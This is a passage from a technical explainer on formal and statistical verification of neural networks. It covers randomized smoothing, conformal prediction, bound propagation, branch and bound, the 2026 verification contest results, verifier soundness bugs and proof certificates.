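Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but take little time to test. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months instead of a million years. They thought this exception would rarely matter, because systems that control machines in real time usually need fast inputs.

Small neural networks partly fit the exception because computers can run them very quickly. Webb and colleagues tested about 55 million random inputs per second. At that speed, it would take less than a minute to show with 95 per cent confidence that a network fails on fewer than one input in a billion. Even testing to the flight requirement, which is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs for a system with ten inputs per second, would take only about seven months.

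Running tests faster doesn't make the test inputs representative of real ones. Suppose one real input in a million shows conditions that the test distribution leaves out, and the network fails on all of these. Its failure rate in use is then at least one in a million, no matter how many tests it passes. To support a claim of one failure in a billion, testers would need to know the distribution of real inputs to about the same precision, and nobody knows the distribution of road traffic that precisely.

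Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Safety standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurements, and he warns that engineers who only follow the standards may miss chances to reduce risk.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues reply that testing doesn't have to supply all the evidence. A self-driving car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check such a system with conventional methods. This gives them some confidence before the car drives at all. The researchers' method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief, such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most ε". It then uses the least favourable of all the prior distributions that fit this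 belief.

Let θ be the prior confidence, b the failure rate that the engineers want to rule out, and n the number of miles without a failure. When b is larger than ε, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The confidence that the failure rate is below b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Take b as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε as 1 per 10 billion miles, about a hundred times safer. The formula gives these distances for 95 per cent confidence:

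| Prior confidence θ | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior confidence cuts the distance by three quarters, while weak confidence increases it. The dispute therefore shifts to the source of the 90 per cent figure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest using the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, but little such record exists for new kinds of machine learning system. They concede that some targets remain too high to verify in practice.

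Another reply is confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that Salako and Muhammad describe. A company first puts only a few cars on the road. Each stretch of safe driving supports a claim about the next stretch, and the company adds cars as the claim gets stronger. This limits the harm while there is little evidence, but the company still has only its prior confidence to justify deploying the first cars.

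### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a claim about every input near a given one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to do this by replacing a classifier with a smoothed version. The smoothed version adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common class.

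The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. Suppose that the original classifier gives the top class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same class for every input within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.3 for p = 0.99. The formula holds because a small shift of the input moves the noisy copies only slightly, so the top class can't lose its majority immediately. Its share of the copies falls fastest when the boundary between the classes is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, and R is the distance to such a boundary.

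The two-neuron network becomes a classifier if inputs are labelled "high" when y is above 1 and "low" otherwise. Take the input (0.8, 0) and noise with σ = 0.1. The nearest boundary, the line x1 = 0.5, is 0.3 away. Suppose 999 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "high". With one failure in 1,000 tests, the upper limit on the share of "low" labels is 4.7/1,000, so p is at least 0.9953 with 95 per cent confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.9953) is 2.6, so the guaranteed distance is 0.26. More samples would bring this distance closer to 0.3.

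The result covers all of the infinitely many inputs within 0.26 of (0.8, 0), including any that an attacker might choose. The estimate of p remains uncertain. At a confidence level of 95 per cent, the sampling procedure overstates p, and so possibly the distance, at most one time in 20. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter level of 99.9 per cent. At that level, an engineer who certifies 1,000 images should expect up to one certificate to rest on an overestimate of p.

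The method needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works on models too large for most verifiers. On ImageNet photographs, 49 per cent of the smoothed classifier's answers were both correct and guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. That distance allows one value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values in an image to change by only a third of the smallest step between colours.

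The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Each guaranteed answer also requires many runs, up to 100,000 in these experiments. Adding more noise can give a larger guaranteed distance, but it lowers accuracy because the images become harder to classify.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a limit that the score on a new input is unlikely to exceed, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The tester runs the model on n random inputs, called the calibration set, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the limit is the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.

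With 99 random inputs to the two-neuron network, the limit is the 95th smallest value of y, usually near 1.81. A new random input has at least a 95 per cent chance of giving a y at or below the limit, because the new value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the sorted values, and only five of them are above the limit.

This 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. For one particular set, the true share of inputs below the limit could easily be 92 or 97 per cent. A tester who wants a firmer claim has to state both a confidence level and a share of inputs. For example, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of inputs give a value no higher than the largest of 299 random results. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/299 is about 1 per cent.

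The calibration inputs and the new input must come from the same source. If a developer calibrates a camera network in clear weather, the guarantee doesn't cover fog. The guarantee also applies only to inputs as a whole, so a model with a 95 per cent guarantee can exceed the limit on every night-time image if such images make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

Some verifiers now include a conformal method. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe one in NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University. It handles larger networks and inputs than NNV's other methods, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a verifier that returned "true" on this basis would not be sound. On the two-neuron network, a limit of 1.81 from 99 samples is a correct 95 per cent guarantee, but the property "y is at most 1.999"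 is false because some inputs give a larger y.

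## Proving a property for every input in a region

Random samples made the false property "y is at most 1.999" look almost as good as the true ones. To tell the false property from the true ones, a verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead of single points. It looks for a number that y cannot exceed anywhere in the region. If that number is 2.5 or less, the property "y is at most 2.5" holds.

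### Interval bounds

The simplest method passes the input ranges through the network one operation at a time. In the two-neuron network, x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, so:

- x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2
- h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 2
- y lies between 0 and 4

The upper bound of 4 is correct, but it proves none of the three properties, since even the weakest requires a maximum of at most 3. The true maximum is 2, and the gap comes entirely from the last addition. h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic does not track which inputs produce each value, so it adds the two maxima even though no single input produces both.

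Computing interval bounds takes only about as long as a couple of ordinary runs of the network. In a deep network, however, each layer starts from the overly wide ranges of the layer before, so the bounds soon become too loose to prove anything.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can avoid some of this loss by keeping a formula in x1 and x2 for as long as possible. ReLU gets in the way because it bends at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that never lies below it. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

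ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is 0.5z + 1. It meets ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest off at z = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0. For the two neurons and their sum this means:

h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1

h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1

y ≤ x1 + 2

The two x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic does not account for. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound proves the first property but not "y is at most 2.5".

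When a network subtracts a neuron's output, the verifier also needs a line below ReLU. It can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the output were h1 − h2, whose true maximum is 2. With α = 1 the upper bound is 3, while α = 0 gives exactly 2. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes linear bounds for deep networks by working backwards from the output. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

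Some verifiers use zonotopes, sets in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. A zonotope also preserves the link between x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. For the two-neuron network, the usual version places y between −1 and 3, so its upper bound is no better.

All these methods work best on small regions. If x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25, both sums are at least 0.25, so both neurons are always active. Such neurons are called stable. They need no approximation, so the verifier gets the exact formula y = 2x1. Only unstable neurons, which are active on one part of the region and inactive on another, make linear bounds inexact.

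### Branch and bound

To prove "y is at most 2.5", a verifier can divide the problem into cases. Branch and bound splits on whether one unstable neuron is active, computes a new bound for each case, and splits again wherever the bound is still too high:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2, at most 3 | Split on the first neuron |
| First neuron inactive | 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1, at most 2 | Done |
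| First neuron active | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, at most 3 | Split on the second neuron |
| Both active | 2x1, at most 2 | Done |
| First active, second inactive | x1 + x2, at most 2 | Done |

The three finished cases cover the whole square, and the maximum of y in each is 2, so y is at most 2.5 everywhere. There are four patterns of active and inactive neurons, but the verifier handled the two in which the first neuron is inactive as a single case. Grouping patterns in this way makes the method practical for larger networks.

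The property "y is at most 1.999" is false, so splitting never lowers the bounds enough to prove it. When both neurons are active, the formula y = 2x1 is exact and reaches 2 at (1, 0). The verifier runs the network on that point and returns it as a counterexample.

Another option is to split the inputs. Cutting the square into four quarters and using linear bounds in each gives maxima of 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1, which is just enough to prove "y is at most 2.5". But input splitting with these bounds can never prove the true property "y is at most 2". In a small square of side s at the corner (1, 1), the second neuron is still unstable and the bound is 2 + s/2, which is above 2 however small s is. Splitting on neurons proves this property with the three cases in the table.

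Halving the range of every input once divides the region into 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, and into 2^3072 pieces for a small colour photograph. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

### SMT solvers and integer programs

Two older kinds of solver work through the same cases in a different order. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. To verify a property, an engineer gives the solver the network's equations and the conditions for a counterexample, as in a VNN-LIB query.

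Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues built a solver of this kind for *Reluplex* (2017). It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its sum and corrects it later.

For the property "y is at most 1.999", the solver might begin with x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. Then y = 2, which violates the property, but h1 is wrong because ReLU(0) is 0. To repair it, the solver raises x1 + x2 to 2, which forces both inputs to 1. The second sum is then 0, so h2 = 0 is correct and (1, 1) is a real counterexample. When repairs don't correct a neuron's value, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, though many neurons never need this.

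NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver records the combination and avoids it from then on. For instance, in a search for y above 2.5, it would find that the first neuron cannot be inactive and would not try that choice again.

A mixed-integer program treats each neuron's state as an unknown a, which must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). For a neuron whose sum z lies between −2 and 2, the conditions are:

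- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ 2a
- h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, because that problem is much easier. The largest possible h is then 0.5z + 1, the same line as before, so the first bound on y is again 3. The solver then fixes the values of a one by one, which amounts to branch and bound on neurons.

The 2s in these conditions come from the interval bounds on z. With looser bounds of −10 and 10, the first bound on y would be 11 instead of 3. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification contest, therefore computes tight ranges with α-CROWN before it uses a mixed-integer solver. It uses this combination only for smaller networks.

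Extra conditions called cutting planes can also tighten the first bound. For the two-neuron network, y ≤ x1 + 1 holds for every pattern of active and inactive neurons. Adding this condition lowers the bound from 3 to 2 without splitting. Finding such conditions automatically is difficult in a large network, and α,β-CROWN has two methods for doing so.

### Why the worst case grows exponentially

A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns of active and inactive neurons. Bounds usually rule out most of these patterns in large groups, but no known method does so for every network.

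The reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Consider the condition "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. One neuron can check it:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

The result is 0 if the condition is true and 1 if it is false. Two more neurons per letter can rule out intermediate values, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network made of these parts has an input with no violations exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore give a fast way to solve all such puzzles, which computer scientists have been looking for for over fifty years.

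The problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed answer is fast, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in less than exponential time. Researchers usually cite *Reluplex* for this result. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports flaws in the earlier proofs but no reason to doubt the result, and it repairs the proofs.

Restricting the network doesn't help much. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for deep networks only four neurons wide. The hard part is determining which neurons are active. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that once that choice is fixed, or if the network has no ReLUs, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers can solve efficiently.

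Verifying some other networks is even harder. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is PSPACE-hard for some quantized networks, which store their numbers with few digits. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. For certain graph neural networks, no algorithm can answer every verification question.

NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't predict how long a particular proof will take. One benchmark in the 2026 contest consisted of 100 logic puzzles, each with up to 100 letters, turned into networks. Four tools solved all of them within the time limit. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. The rewritten network is harder to verify, so the difficulty depends on how a network is built as well as on what it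 does.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case for verifiers is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 networks to replace a table of advice that was too large to fit in an aircraft's computer. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and its five outputs are scores for the possible pieces of advice.

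The researchers who built Reluplex wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The contest uses four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions.

In 2017 these networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) completed all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 checks.

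Linear bounds without splitting are not enough to prove most of the true properties here. The basic entry SuperSimple runs a gradient search, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 counterexamples.

A counterexample on one of these networks doesn't necessarily mean a collision. A network that breaks the rule about distant, slow aircraft gives a needless warning, which is a fault but not dangerous. Each proof covers every combination of inputs within stated ranges, far more than any set of simulated flights, but it applies only to a single piece of advice, not to what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

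### Results from the 2026 contest

The main track of the contest had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions, and a second track had six benchmarks and 245 questions. The 2025 contest, according to Kaulen and colleagues, had 16 and 9 benchmarks. Each benchmark counts equally in the final score, with 100 points for the best tool on it, so the maximum in the main track was 2,400. These are the results for the top five of the 13 tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

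| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,150 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 665 |

The leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run many cases at once on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN also uses the condition that defines each case, such as "the first neuron is inactive", when computing its bounds. In 2025 its developers added a step that discards the parts of a case already known to be safe. They report that this step cut the running time by more than half on one control problem. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote largely with an AI coding tool, combines most of the methods described above.

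SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. That comparison is slightly unfair, because Ladner and colleagues count 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple solved at least one question on 16 benchmarks. On those alone, the totals are:

| | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,607 | 1,087 |
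| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 |
| SuperSimple's share | 34% | 93% |

One sentence-classification benchmark supplied 662 of the counterexamples, and both tools found all of them. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple's share falls to 81 per cent of the counterexamples and 32 per cent of the proofs. A few simple techniques therefore find most of the known counterexamples, but most of the proofs need branch and bound or something equally complex.

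The choice of questions exaggerates the gap between the winner and SuperSimple in the number of properties proved. Two of the benchmarks, for networks that sort small photographs into 100 or 200 classes, leave out every question that basic CROWN can answer. The winner proved 266 properties on these benchmarks and SuperSimple proved none, but the selection nearly guaranteed that SuperSimple would do badly. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 questions, so an engineer with a similar network might not need a sophisticated verifier.

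The winner failed to solve 209 questions, 190 of which came from five benchmarks of image classifiers. Time limits explain some of these failures. One of the five benchmarks allows only 30 seconds per question because its designers wanted to encourage fast verification.

### Network size, inputs and regions

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a proof is possible. Some of the benchmarks show how much the other factors matter:

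| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The entire state space | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | A whole square | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value within 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
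| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | Every pixel value within 1 to 15 steps | 36 of 45 |
| VGGNet-16, for large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |

The largest network, VGGNet-16, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all the VGGNet-16 questions and only 62 per cent of the transformer questions. Time limits for VGGNet-16 averaged 20 minutes, and some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

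Verifiers can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters over the whole input space when the networks have only two inputs. However, the lattice networks have a special structure, and many of their weights are zero.

No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers. The winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of the questions about them, and the other nine remain unanswered. These networks round their weights to −1 or 1, and each pixel could change by up to 15 on a 0-to-255 scale.

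Regions around images can be extremely small. In a benchmark about a robot's camera, the winner solved 99 of 100 questions, but the typical region covers camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. A real robot's camera shakes by more than that, so an engineer would need proofs for a great many adjoining regions to cover ordinary movement.

### Certified training

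Certified training changes the network itself, so that interval and linear bounds come out tighter. For each training image, it goes through four steps:

1. Choose a region around the image.
2. Compute interval bounds on the score of every class over this region.
3. Combine the lowest score of the correct class with the highest scores of the others.
4. Adjust the weights to improve this worst case.

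Suppose the correct class scores between 3 and 5 over the region, and its closest rival scores between 1 and 4. In the worst case, the rival scores 4 and the correct class scores 3, so the bounds don't prove that the label stays the same. Training pushes the two ranges apart until they no longer overlap.

Certified training loses some accuracy, as the two-neuron network illustrates. Its true maximum is 2, but its interval bound is 4. A network that computes 2 × ReLU(x1) has the same maximum and an interval bound of exactly 2, so certified training would tend to favour it. But its output does not depend on x2. At (0.2, −0.9) it outputs 0.4 where the original outputs 1.1, and if x2 matters to the task, it will make more mistakes.

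Adversarial training avoids part of this drawback by using the worst input that a gradient search can find in the region. That input may not be the true worst case, though, and the resulting networks can be hard to verify. In 2024, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues proposed MTL-IBP, a compromise that trains on a weighted average of the two losses.

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers for the 2026 contest and then tried to verify each on 10,000 test images with α,β-CROWN. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier also proved that the label stays the same within the region:

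| Dataset and largest pixel change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 401 |

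Even the most accurate of these networks is much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Requiring robustness to changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 reduces the number of images the network labels correctly by more than a quarter.

The verifier spent about 35 days of computing time on the 2,994 questions, out of 60,000, that it left undecided, so some comparisons remain open. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the normal network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one. Depending on the answers to the undecided questions, the true share of robust images is between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the normal network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wide one. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and its lower certified accuracy may reflect only the limits of the verifier. Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck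 for this research, since better training has little practical value if nobody can establish the guarantee in a reasonable time.

He then chose 60 of these questions for the contest, 18 of them from the undecided group. The winner solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

### Networks that control a machine

A network that steers a vehicle affects its own next input. To prove that the vehicle stays safe, a verifier must track the set of possible positions through many rounds of control, and any overestimate in one round enlarges the starting set for the next. If each round made the set 10 per cent too wide, after 50 rounds it would be more than 100 times its true width.

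Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report on a separate contest for such systems in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than the image classifiers, but some problems were still too hard for every tool. In one of these, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations suggest that it does, but the computed sets grow too fast for the tools to prove it.

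Training for verifiability also helps here. One benchmark has two versions of a controller that steers a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained the first on individual inputs and the second on sets of inputs. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach verified only the second.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, uses nine small networks that advise a pilot once a second. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another and is descending, and it must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. For a descent of 19.5 feet per second, two tools proved that it does, both for a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations and for one who always chooses the worst. At 22.5 feet per second, the property holds for the first pilot but fails for the second. The original property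 is stronger than either result because it covers every possible sequence of choices by the pilot.

The tools also found violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, but better advice would not have prevented them all. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the rules allow. No network could satisfy the property from that starting point, so the counterexample shows a fault in the specification rather than the controller.

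## Errors in proofs and gaps between the proof and the deployed model

A verifier checks whether a property holds for a mathematical description of a network. A result of "true" can mislead an engineer if the verifier has a bug, if the deployed network computes slightly different numbers than the description specifies, or if the property leaves out the inputs that matter.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

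Ladner and colleagues count each tool's incorrect results in the main track, including violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright, have no entry.

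The table counts false proofs and bad counterexamples together, but false proofs are more serious because they are harder to catch. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, whereas a false proof provides no input to test. At least some of Agate's errors were bad counterexamples. Its developer describes it as an early version in which a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out.

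The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a question. They count a "true" answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes earns full points. A low count of wrong answers can therefore mean little. SobolBox's "true" answers are only guesses, yet 204 of them counted as correct and at most two as wrong.

### SoundnessBench

In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark on vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

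Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a set of questions to catch such errors. They train small networks that contain counterexamples known only to the testers:

1. Choose random inputs with random labels, and a region around each.
2. For half of the regions, pick a point near the edge and assign it the wrong label. This is the planted counterexample.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at the planted points, by a small margin, and the right label wherever a gradient search looks for failures.
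4. Attack the finished network with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a collection of other attacks. Discard any planted counterexample in a region where an attack succeeds.

The regions without planted counterexamples prevent developers from assuming that every property is false.

Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 remained after the last step. They occupy very small areas. In one network, the regions extended 0.5 in each direction, but the planted points were on average only about 0.0003 from a correctly labeled point.

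Any "true" on one of these 206 questions exposes a bug. These counts follow from the percentages that Zhou and colleagues report:

| Verifier | False proofs | Questions about supported networks |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the bug. Checking one tool against the other could have missed it, because both could produce the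 same false proof, just as two classifiers can agree on the same wrong label.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to a commercial solver.

Finding no errors in a tool with SoundnessBench is weaker evidence than finding one. The benchmark's networks are small and its data are artificial, so it may miss bugs in kinds of layer it doesn't include. A tool that seldom returns "true" also has fewer chances to be wrong, and one that always returned "unknown" would make no errors.

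The 2026 contest included 60 questions of this kind, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Its 100 logic puzzles also test correctness, because their designer knew which half had a solution. But Ladner and colleagues say that using known answers to score the tools is still only a plan for future contests.

Developers can also test the bounds a verifier computes for neurons inside the network. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the neurons' values with the bounds it has computed. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1.5 for h1 in the two-neuron network, running the network on the input (1, 1), where h1 is 2, would expose the error. This check can catch bounds that are too narrow even when the verifier's final answer is right.

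### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in about two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It came second in the 2026 contest, solving 3,108 questions to the winner's 3,164, and has no recorded errors. This shows that a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly, but not whether its proofs should be trusted.

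Its 1,161 counterexamples need no trust, because the organisers ran the networks on them. Its 1,947 proofs counted as correct because nobody refuted them.

The totals give a rough estimate of how hard the contest tested those proofs. The winner found 21 more counterexamples than Vibecheck, so on at least 21 questions Vibecheck missed a known counterexample and could have reported a false proof. The contest recorded no errors by Vibecheck. Even if the 21 questions were a random sample, which they are not, the 3/n rule means that no errors in 21 trials would still allow an error rate of about 14 per cent on such questions.

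Agreement between tools gives further support, and the totals imply that the winner proved at least 1,700 of the same properties. But Vibecheck uses some of the same techniques, and the pooling bug shows that two leading tools can both be wrong.

An engineer who relies on any large verifier faces these doubts, whether or not an AI tool wrote the code, and reading the code is seldom a practical way to resolve them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms, and a direct proof of its correctness as close to infeasible.

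### Proof certificates

A verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm. The engineer then has to trust only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

For a true property, the certificate is a tree of cases with a reason why each case contains no counterexample. The earlier proof that "y is at most 2.5" had three finished cases. In each, the verifier can list numbers by which to multiply the input limits so that they add up to a bound on y:

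| Case | What holds for y | Limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | y ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1 | 0.5 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 0.5 × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | y = 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | y = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

A counterexample must have y above 2.5, which contradicts the last column. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Once a solver has found them, checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

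*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a checker for Marabou. The checker confirms that the certificate starts from the original question, then goes through the tree. At each step it checks that any intermediate claim, such as the straight line above a ReLU in the first row, follows from a permitted rule. If rounding errors led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at that case and the checker warns the user. Another solver can then try to supply a correct proof of that case alone.

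Certificates can be very large, because a proof may need an enormous number of cases.

The checker itself may contain errors. Marabou's first checker was written in C++, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that users had reason to doubt its rounding and its code. The team rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved mathematical results behind the algorithm, including its use of the Farkas lemma.

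Certificates do not yet cover the fastest methods. Many verifiers save time by abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs enclose those of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that existing proof-producing verifiers do not support abstraction. They propose a method, which they call preliminary, that combines a proof of the property for the simpler network with a proof that its outputs enclose those of the original. The contest doesn't require certificates, though its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

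### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a correct proof usually concerns exact arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. Consider the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

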